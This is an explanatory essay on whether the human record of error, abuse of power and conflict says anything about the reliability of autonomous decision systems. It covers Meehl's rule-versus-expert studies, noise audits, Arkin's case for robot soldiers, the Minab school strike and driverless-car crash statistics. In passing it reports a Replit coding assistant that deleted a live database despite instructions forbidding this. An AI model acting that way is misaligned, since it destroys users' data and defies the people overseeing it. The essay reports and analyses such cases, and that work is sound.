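# Human error and conflict as evidence about the reliability of autonomous decision-making systems

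## The question and the terms it needs

Autonomous decision-making systems are machines that act on their own conclusions, without a person approving each decision beforehand. They might refuse a loan, brake a car or issue a refund. People used to make nearly all such decisions and still make many of them, so arguments about whether to rely on the machines usually start from how well people have done. The human record is mixed. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial disasters, estimated that human error plays a part in 60 to 80 percent of accidents. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), an American report on hospital safety, says there is reason to believe the same is true of health care. The human record also includes officials abusing their powers and states going to war.

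Perrow's figure is a share of accidents, so it leaves out every operation that people completed safely. It also doesn't compare people with machines doing the same job. Many people still draw firm conclusions about machines from the human record, and those conclusions contradict one another. Defining a few terms helps explain why.

### Advising, deciding and deciding alone

An *autonomous decision system* is a machine system whose outputs take effect without a person approving each one. An advisory system gives its output to someone who can reject it. The same software can be used either way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents. An agent here is a language model (an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer and act) that can use tools and is allowed to take a series of actions towards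 a goal. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, whereas a customer-service chatbot's answer takes effect without anyone reviewing it. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

Engineers have long used scales to describe the levels between the two. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can read the logs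 and press an emergency off-switch. At these top two levels, most outputs take effect without anyone's approval. Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a simple one run all day on a narrow task. Feng and colleagues also warn that approvers lose interest and start to rubber-stamp requests, in which case a system that is nominally only an adviser is making the decisions.

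*Unsupervised authority* is a narrower idea: the power to make decisions that take effect without anyone checking them or being able to reverse them in time. A spam filter is an autonomous decision system, but it has little unsupervised authority over a message that the user can retrieve from the junk folder. A system that launches an interceptor missile on its own may have a great deal. An off-switch helps only if the harm arrives slowly, because it can't undo an action already taken. People can also hold unsupervised authority, as do a ruler whom no court can overrule and an armed guard working alone at night, so the history of human power is relevant here.

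*Reliability* is how consistently a decision-maker performs acceptably across repeated cases and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. The definition includes severity because a success rate doesn't measure it. For example, two systems may each get 99 cases in 100 right, but in the remaining case one misspells a name and the other deletes the file.

### What people get wrong, and how

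The standard classification of human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. By his definition, as the Institute of Medicine reports it, an error occurs when a planned series of mental or physical steps fails to achieve its intended result, and the failure is not due to chance. A *slip* is an observable fault of execution, as when a doctor chooses the right drug and means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg. A *lapse* is a fault of execution that others cannot observe, such as forgetting a step. In a *mistake*, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the diagnosis was wrong. Any of the three can be serious, and patients die from slips as well as from mistakes.

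A *violation* differs from an error in that the person knows the rule and deliberately breaks it. Reason (2000) recounts in *Human error* that the operators at Chernobyl violated plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems. Most violations are more ordinary. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes them as usually well-meaning shortcuts by people who want to get the job done, and says that sabotage is rare. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) treats errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation, so the remedies differ. Better design reduces slips, which training cannot eliminate, but training does help with mistakes. To reduce violations, managers have to find out why people think the rule is not worth following.

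Human failure also has a pattern. Reason argues that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is involved, so dismissing the person who erred leaves those circumstances in place for the replacement. If the replacement is a machine, whether it makes similar errors depends largely on what those circumstances are.

Applying these classes to machines takes some care. Reason's definition depends on what the actor intended, and a machine's intended outcome has to come, at least initially, from the people who set the task. Violations are harder still to apply. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. The deletion looks like a violation from the outside, but classing it as one in Reason's sense assumes that the assistant had something like a motive, and whether machines have anything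 like motives is part of the dispute.

### Bias and noise

Reason sorts errors by how they arise, while statisticians sort them by their pattern across decisions. *Bias* is error in the same direction each time, and *noise* is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

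Suppose that the right payment on an insurance claim is £100, and that a firm has two assessors, one of whom would pay £100 and the other £120. Their errors are £0 and £20, so the bias, or average error, is £10. Each payment is also £10 away from the assessors' average of £110, and that spread is the noise. The mean squared error is (0 + 400) / 2 = 200, which is the squared bias plus the squared noise, 10² + 10². If the firm replaces both assessors with a rule that always pays £110, the mean squared error falls to 100 because the noise is gone, even though the rule is never right and one of the assessors was. A rule that always pays £125 also has no noise, but its mean squared error is 625. Removing noise reduces the mean squared error only if the squared bias grows by less than the squared noise removed.

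Noise is easy to overlook because nobody can detect it in a single decision. An organisation can find it by giving the same realistic case to several employees who do the same job and comparing their answers. Kahneman calls this a noise audit, and it works even when nobody knows the right answer. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit showed that they differed by about 55 percent.

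A fixed formula has no noise of this kind, because the same inputs always give the same output, but not every machine is a fixed formula. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The models still often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Machine learning researchers usually call this scatter *variance*, though strictly variance is the square of the noise figure in the example above.

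### Two arguments from one record

If a clerk in a benefits office decides 2 cases in 100 wrongly, one response is that the office should give the cases to a machine. This is the *replacement argument*, the inference from "people err often" to "machines should decide instead". Another response is that a machine given the clerk's job will make mistakes as the clerk did, and that a machine given a ruler's powers will abuse them as rulers have. This is the *carry-over argument*, the inference from "people err, abuse power and fight" to "machines with the same authority will too". Both arguments start from the same facts and feel stronger when those facts are more damning, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

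In *Governing by Algorithm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) makes a careful version of the replacement argument. He writes that people and the public institutions they staff are biased and noisy, whereas algorithms eliminate noise and can also counteract cognitive biases, because they rely on statistical predictors and take no mental shortcuts. The claim about noise fits fixed rules better than it fits the newest systems, because language-model agents vary between runs. Sunstein also concedes that an algorithm can encode or perpetuate discrimination if its inputs, or the outcomes it has to predict, are themselves products of discrimination. This is a limited version of the carry-over argument, in which the human failing enters the machine through the data. The two arguments are compatible if they concern different failings, since a machine could avoid a clerk's slips and still reproduce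 all of the office's old prejudice.

Each argument needs a premise that the human record does not supply. The replacement argument needs the machine's own error rate on the same cases, and we can't infer that from the clerk's error rate of 2 in 100. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that officials should ask whether digital algorithms would work better than the current human procedures, not whether they are perfect. The carry-over argument needs a reason to think that whatever made the clerk err is also present in the machine. It is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when such arguments are strong.

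### When a likeness supports a prediction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an argument by analogy infers that because two things are alike in certain known respects, a further feature of the first, or a similar one, also belongs to the second. In a 1966 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing the two things side by side. Her simplest example, reproduced in Bartha (2015), *Analogy in the natural sciences*, compares the Earth with the Moon to consider whether humans live on the Moon. Known similarities, such as both being spherical, form the *positive analogy*. Known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, form the *negative analogy*. Features of the Earth that the enquirer does not yet know whether the Moon shares, such as human inhabitants, form the *neutral analogy*. An argument by analogy is meant to show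 that one of these neutral features belongs in the positive analogy.

Hesse required that the known similarities in an analogy be causally connected with the predicted feature, and that no essential part of the cause be among the known differences. Counting similarities is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately absurd example. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments, but no one should infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of the same colour do. Similarly, the Earth and the Moon are both round, but this does not support a prediction that people live on the Moon, because roundness does not cause a planet to be inhabited. Air helps keep people alive, and the Moon has none.

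The same encyclopedia entry calls Hesse's rule too restrictive. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that lightning too would be drawn to metal points. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one, but he ended it with "Let the experiment be made." When the causal link is unknown, an analogy can make a prediction worth testing but cannot replace the test.

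Here are the clerk and a machine that might do the clerk's job, laid out in Hesse's manner.

| | Clerk | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | reads the claimant's form | reads the same form |
| Known likeness | applies the office's rules | applies the same rules |
| Known difference | tires during the afternoon | does not tire |
| Known difference | works in one office | runs in every office |
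| Not yet known | decides 2 cases in 100 wrongly | ? |

If the clerk's errors come from tiredness, the two rows of likenesses have nothing to do with the cause, and the clerk's record gives no reason to expect the same errors from the machine. If they come from a badly designed date box, in which 3/4 can mean the third of April or the fourth of March, the cause includes the form that both use. There is then some reason to expect the machine to make errors with the same box, though we don't know how often. Differences need the same scrutiny, because they can favour either the clerk or the machine. A machine that does not tire lacks one cause of slips, but if it also does not fear dismissal, it lacks one restraint on violations.

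Suppose the office does measure the machine's error rate and finds that it is 1 in 100, lower than the clerk's. The machine may still do more harm. Clerks in different offices tend to make mistakes on different cases, so a claimant wrongly refused by one might be approved by another. If every office runs the same program, it makes the same mistakes everywhere, which engineers call *correlated failure*, and people with an ambiguous date of birth are refused wherever they apply.

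Writers hold four competing views on what human error and conflict show about autonomous systems. The first is that human error is reason enough to let machines decide. The second is that people are more reliable than a list of their errors suggests. The other two concern the analogy between people and machines. Some writers expect human failings, including the appetite for power, to reappear in machines, while others think machines differ from people too much for the human record to predict anything. Evidence can bear on four of the disputed questions: who errs less on measurable tasks, whether machines err in the same way as people, whether they come into conflict for the same reasons, and whether good behavior in tests continues without supervision.

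## The view that human error is a reason to let machines decide

People often cite only human error when they argue that machines should replace human decision-makers. Advocates of driverless cars, for example, cite the claim that drivers are to blame for 94 percent of crashes, but this doesn't show how often driverless cars crash. The argument is much stronger where researchers have given the same cases to people and to a machine and counted how often each was right. Psychologists have made such comparisons for nearly a century, and in the early ones a clerk using a points table took the place of the machine.

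### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the question its standard form in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by asking whether an expert or a fixed rule is more often right when both use the same facts to predict what someone will do. Suppose a parole board or a college counsellor has a file on a person. An expert can read the file and form an impression, which Meehl called clinical prediction. Or a clerk can apply a fixed rule to the facts, such as an equation or a table of points, which psychologists now call mechanical prediction. Meehl was comparing only ways of combining the facts, so a rule may use a psychiatrist's ratings as well as a date of birth.

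The earliest comparison dates from 1928, as Grove and Meehl (1996) recount in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as type of crime, age and number of earlier offences, favoured each offender's success. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and Meehl's book gives the scores of two of them, which Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When the two predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, a little better than the count's 76 percent. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists also set some cases aside as doubtful, whereas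 the count covered everyone.

In a later study, Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions with those of an equation for the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into the equation. The five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had both numbers along with further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Even with the extra information, they were no more accurate than the equation. For women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades and the equation's had 0.70 (1 would be perfect, and 0 no better than chance). For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl did not count the difference for men as significant in 1954, although Grove and Meehl did four decades later.

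Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those made by a rule, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. He cautioned that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and that little was known about how good the clinicians were. He also noted that some researchers had tested an equation on the same people they had used to fit it, which makes the equation look more accurate than it is.

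### What the later studies found

The main test of Meehl's result is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects from medical diagnosis to success in a job. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate than human judgment on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and judgment was substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equal.

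For one of these tallies, Grove and Meehl accepted a study only if both methods had predicted outcomes for the same people, because otherwise one method might have had easier cases. They counted one method as better if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By this standard, the rule did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two tied in 64. The experts had more information than the rule in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference. The 8 studies in which the experts did better had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and the experts' extra information.

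A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), had similar results. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that the statistical method did better in 52 percent of the meta-analysis's 48 comparisons, the experts did better in 10 percent, and the two were similarly accurate in 38 percent.

Grove and Meehl argue that when a rule and an expert predict equally well, the tie should count for the rule, because a rule generally costs less. That is a good reason for a college to stop paying five counsellors to predict grades, but it doesn't show that human error disqualifies people from deciding, since in a tie the rule makes about as many errors as they do. Even a rule that clearly beats an expert can make many mistakes. If the rule is right in 60 cases out of 100 and the expert is right in 50, the rule is still wrong in 40.

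### Why a simple rule beats an expert

Suppose that 100 people on parole have identical files, and that 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times. An expert who knows that about 70 percent of such people succeed might instead predict success for 70 of them and failure for 30. If nothing in the files shows which 30 will fail, the expert can expect to be right about 49 times among the 70 and 9 times among the 30, or 58 times in all. That is 12 fewer than the rule, because the expert treats identical cases differently.

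Real experts vary for less deliberate reasons. They get tired, or give a striking detail more weight one day than the next. A formula applies the same weights to the last file of the day as to the first. This consistency helps even when the weights aren't especially good, as Burgess showed by giving all his factors equal weight.

Several early studies suggest that experts are better at observing than at combining their observations. In one study that Pollock excerpts, skilled readers of case files rated particular features of an interview, and a crude formula combined their ratings into a forecast of the client's progress. On a fresh sample of 47 clients, its forecasts correlated 0.52 with the outcome. The readers' own overall predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. Grove and Meehl describe a similar result from 1941 for 343 patients with schizophrenia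 about to have electroshock therapy. A 30-item scale, which drew on psychiatrists' impressions of the patients, predicted the right category of outcome for about 81 percent of them, while the psychiatric staff did so for about 45 percent. The scale still relied on people to supply its facts, so errors in those facts could lead to wrong predictions.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein extended the argument to ordinary offices. In their best-known noise audit, two underwriters at an insurance company who priced the same policy typically differed by 55 percent of the average of their two prices. If one asked for $9,500, a typical colleague would ask for about $16,700. The company's claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, differed by 43 percent. What a customer pays therefore depends heavily on who happens to handle the file, and a formula would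 remove that dependence.

A noise audit can show that two underwriters priced the same policy differently, so at least one of them is wrong, but not whether a formula would be more accurate. Testing that requires comparing the formula's prices with what the policies eventually cost the insurer, as studies in Meehl's tradition compared predictions with outcomes.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. Suppose a table of past behaviour shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table, which doesn't account for broken legs. Experts can notice unusual facts that nobody thought to include in the rule, and it seems foolish to stop them from acting on those facts.

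Meehl accepted this but replied that the experts' exceptions need to be scored like any other predictions. In the earlier example of 100 people on parole, the rule predicts success every time and is right 70 times. If an expert overrules it in 10 cases and 6 of those people fail, the number of correct predictions rises to 72. If only 4 of them fail, it drops to 68. Overruling the rule improves accuracy only when the expert is right in more than half of those cases, and an expert's confidence is not evidence of that.

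Experts in most of the 136 studies had information that the rule lacked, so they could have caught exceptions that it missed, yet they were seldom more accurate. In another study in Pollock's notes, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Eleven were less accurate than an equation that used two numbers, and the other three were not significantly better. Counsellors who adjusted the equation's prediction tended to make it worse, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Poor predictors did as well as good ones once they had the equation's table.

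That study comes closest to what the replacement argument recommends. Most of the research shows that a rule predicts well, which would also be a reason to give its output to an expert as advice. If the expert's changes make the output worse, there is a case for leaving the expert out. Grove and Meehl also object to the compromise of using both a rule and expert judgment, because someone with a file and a prediction to make still has to combine the facts by one method or the other.

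### Which decisions the evidence covers

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist, accepts the evidence but disputes the conclusions people draw from it. He argues that the rules won almost by definition because of how Meehl set up the contest. The questions had a small number of possible answers, the facts were in a form that a machine could process, and Meehl judged each method by its average score over many cases.

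Recht proves that under these conditions the best possible method is always a statistical rule. Sort people into groups whose recorded facts are identical, and let *q* be the share of a group for whom the outcome happens. Anyone limited to those facts has no basis for treating two members of the group differently, so the best prediction depends only on *q* and the scoring method. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. For the parole group, *q* is 0.7. Forecasting 0.7 for everyone gives an average score of 0.21, and no other forecast does better. An expert whose forecasts for these people alternate between 0.5 and 0.9 averages 0.25. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to describe how the agreed scoring method determines the best strategy.

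The proof is narrower than his phrase "a rigged game" suggests, because it identifies the best rule only in hindsight, when *q* is known. Anyone building a rule in advance has to estimate *q* from past cases, and an expert could in principle estimate it better. The 136 studies show that experts rarely did, even against crude rules, which no theorem could have established. Recht's point about scope is harder to answer. Researchers could run these contests only on problems that already suited a machine, so the results don't extend to other kinds of decisions.

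Some important decisions meet all three conditions. A borrower repays a loan or defaults, the lender has an application form and a credit history, and a bank with a million customers cares about the average. Pricing car insurance, flagging stolen credit cards and filtering spam are similar. Bail decisions and reading medical scans come close. By contrast, Recht mentions a doctor operating on a patient with an extremely rare condition, for whom there may be no useful group of past cases. A diplomat drafting a treaty has no short list of possible outcomes, and judges deciding where a child should live may not agree on what a good result would be.

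Recht doubts that the average is always what matters, even where it can be calculated. For the person whose parole is at stake, the effect on their own life matters more than the board's success rate. Doctors and judges also weigh benefits that the score leaves out. An organisation can build some of these into the score by penalising worse errors more heavily, but it has to choose the penalties beforehand, and it can't get them from a formula.

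Statistical rules also become less accurate over time, because they depend on the future resembling the past, and populations change. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years.

Recht observes that language models are letting machines read more kinds of information, such as a doctor's written notes. More decisions can therefore meet the second condition, but Meehl's results don't carry over to the new systems. The meta-analyses tested fixed procedures that always give the same answer to the same facts, whereas a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next. Researchers have to measure anew how well a language model performs against people on a given task. Meehl never proposed to do away with clinicians, and thought them indispensable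 for open-ended questions.

### Arkin's case for robots in war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, applies the replacement argument to war, where errors do the most harm. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Those laws require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, and forbid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Arkin thinks robots need only do better than people, and he doesn't expect them to be perfect. He cites surveys of soldiers to show how much room there is for improvement.

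His main source is a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by a US Army mental-health team. About 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines reported mistreating civilians, for instance by kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

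Arkin expects better from robots because of what he thinks goes wrong in soldiers. A robot has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It doesn't get angry or want revenge for a dead friend. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also points out that people under stress tend to see what they expect to see. His example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while crew members reported that it was diving.

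To put these advantages into practice, Arkin designed software he calls an ethical governor. It sits between a robot's targeting program and its weapon, checks each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war, and blocks any that breaks one.

The *Vincennes* is a good example for Arkin because the machine's data were right and the people misread them. But his argument lacks what made Meehl's convincing, a score for the machine on the same cases. Arkin compares soldiers who were surveyed with robots he hopes engineers will build. The survey is also a rough measure of human error, because the share of soldiers who admit to ever mistreating a civilian is not an error rate per decision, and many of the answers concern attitudes. The answers do show that anger goes with abuse, and a robot without anger would lack that cause, but they don't show how often the robot would mistake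 a civilian for a fighter.

In US military tests that became known in 2024, human analysts outperformed a machine at a related task, identifying objects in images. Analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were right 84 percent of the time, while the Maven system was right about 60 percent of the time. Maven did even worse outside deserts. These are measured results, but they are old for the field, and recognising a truck is only a small part of obeying the laws of war.

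The governor can block an attack on a school only if something in the system identifies the building as a school. Better image recognition would only partly fix this weakness.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which by then combined more than 150 kinds of data, to help select targets. The Arms Control Association, in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls Maven a decision-support program. It was therefore not an autonomous weapon, and people were supposed to review its recommendations.

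The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Its sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a 2018 satellite image shows bright paint, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An intelligence analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven with its old military classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

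According to the same officials, the White House's demand for an overwhelming assault left little time to catch the error. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Maven had cut some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also dismantled most of its teams for preventing civilian harm. At Central Command, which ran the attack, the team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team looked at the site. The officials said some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why.

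A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Some earlier reports also cleared the technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed the error on people working from outdated information. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, relays a New York Times report that an internal inquiry had traced the mistake to old data, not to the technology.

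The Pentagon has not published findings that could settle this. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation and promised to share the truth "when we have it", as Fox News reported in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By September, officials were describing the report as all but complete. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission, whose conclusions are not binding,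 said that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The only public accounts of AI's role still come from unnamed officials and a company with an interest in the answer.

A supporter of the replacement argument can fairly say that most of the failures in these accounts are human. People left a wrong classification in a database for years, filed the correction where no targeteer would see it, and dismissed most of the staff who might have asked questions. Military experts cited by Semafor say that computer vision could have compared new satellite images with old ones if a reviewer had asked for it. A system that automatically made this comparison for every target might have saved the school.

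But removing people from the process would not by itself have prevented the attack. An autonomous weapon using the same database would have started from the same false entry, and Arkin's governor would have had no basis for blocking the attack. The reported causes did not include the anger or fear that Arkin hopes to remove. The officials' account also suggests that the software changed how people behaved, since some of them relied on Maven for a check it was not making. Speed can also weaken human checks. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* mentions reports that Israeli soldiers in Gaza sometimes had 20 seconds to validate a target, and warns that human control under such conditions may be only nominal.

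The Minab case does not provide the missing error rate for people or machines. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, and no public count shows how many others were mistakes, or how many mistakes the same staff would have made without Maven. Tests of other systems don't provide these rates either. The evaluation firm Vals AI asked language models to find military targets in satellite photographs of Minab. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of its responses and OpenAI's three models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. However, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) cautions that the firm did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. Anthropic says that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons,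 according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

The question of whether a building is a military target has two possible answers, and much of the evidence is already in databases, but it meets Meehl's remaining condition only if someone checks after each strike whether the answer was right. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that this check matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and an AI that merely copies the way armies now work can make the same error faster.

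## The view that people are more reliable than their errors suggest

The record of human error comes mostly from investigations, which begin only after something has gone wrong. When a driver sees a child step into the road and brakes in time, nobody files a report. Some researchers therefore think the record makes people look less reliable than they are, because it counts their failures and leaves out a far larger number of successes.

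*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a story about Allied bombers in the Second World War. A team deciding where to add armour mapped the bullet holes on aircraft that had returned, and at first planned to protect the places with the most holes. Abraham Wald, a statistician, realised that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back, so those places needed the armour. The bomber team had no data on the aircraft that were lost, whereas aviation safety has detailed files on the few flights that failed and very little on what crews did to keep the others safe.

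### Where the 94 percent came from

The claim that drivers are to blame for 94 percent of crashes goes back to *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a two-page note from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. The note covers 5,470 crashes that the agency's investigators examined at the scene between 2005 and 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each one, the investigators identified the event that led to the first impact, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and then the immediate reason for that event, which NHTSA calls the *critical reason*. It is often the last failure in a chain, and investigators normally chose only one per crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the surroundings, such as an icy road, in 2 percent. In the remaining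 crashes, they didn't know the critical reason.

Suppose a driver with worn tyres takes a bend too fast, where trees hide the warning sign, and skids into a wall. A clear sign or better tyres might have prevented the crash. But an investigator who has to pick the last failure will probably pick the driver's speed and count the sign and the tyres only as associated factors.

NHTSA warned in the note that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and doesn't assign fault. The agency also admitted that its investigators inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily see a bald tyre but might miss a fault in the steering.

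NHTSA then ignored its own warning. Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* recounts that the agency's web page on automated vehicles called it a "critical and tragic fact" that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error. Jack Danielson of NHTSA told a congressional committee much the same in 2017, according to Streetsblog. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the federal board that investigates transport disasters, called the figure misleading and dangerous in an interview carried in Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed the figure within days. Homendy, who did not offer a better percentage, told Streetsblog in *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) that the number had let road designers, carmakers and regulators avoid responsibility, and that driverless car companies had used it to promise that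 their cars would fix the problem.

Even an accurate percentage of this kind would not show that people drive badly. If drivers, cars and roads all became ten times less likely to fail, there would be far fewer crashes, but the drivers' share would still be 94 percent. The share can even rise while people improve. In a white paper described by The Air Current, the aircraft developer Wisk cites a Boeing finding that human error accounts for around 80 percent of aeroplane accidents today, whereas mechanical failure accounted for 80 percent in the earliest days of flight. Wisk presents this as a reason to remove the pilot, but pilots' share of accidents would have grown even if pilots had become much safer, as long as engines and airframes had improved faster.

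### Which errors a driverless car would avoid

A self-driving car still has to choose a speed and predict what other people will do. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, asked how many crashes would remain if every car drove itself but took the same risks as people. Its researchers reviewed more than 5,000 case files from NHTSA's survey and sorted the drivers' errors into five kinds: failing to perceive a hazard, wrongly predicting what others would do, planning badly (by speeding, for example), handling the car badly, and being incapacitated by drink, illness or sleep.

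IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) assumes that a driverless car would see better than a person and would never be drunk or asleep. It would therefore avoid crashes that involved only errors of perception (23 percent of the total) and those that involved an incapacitated driver (10 percent), or about a third altogether. Most of the others, 61 percent of all crashes, came from driving decisions such as speeding or misjudging another driver's intentions. IIHS gives the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software at first had trouble identifying Herzberg at the roadside. After identifying her, it failed to predict that she would cross, and then failed to make the right manoeuvre to avoid her.

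Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds* reports that Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, replied that the study was wrong to limit which crashes automated cars could prevent. The objection is fair if people take the third as a forecast, because engineers can program a car never to speed, and IIHS itself concluded that they should, even when passengers would like to go faster. The estimate is also optimistic in assuming that sensors work perfectly and that software causes no new kinds of crash. Still, the automated cars now on the road seem to have done better than a third. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), another IIHS study, found that Waymo's driverless taxis had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

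### Counting what does not happen

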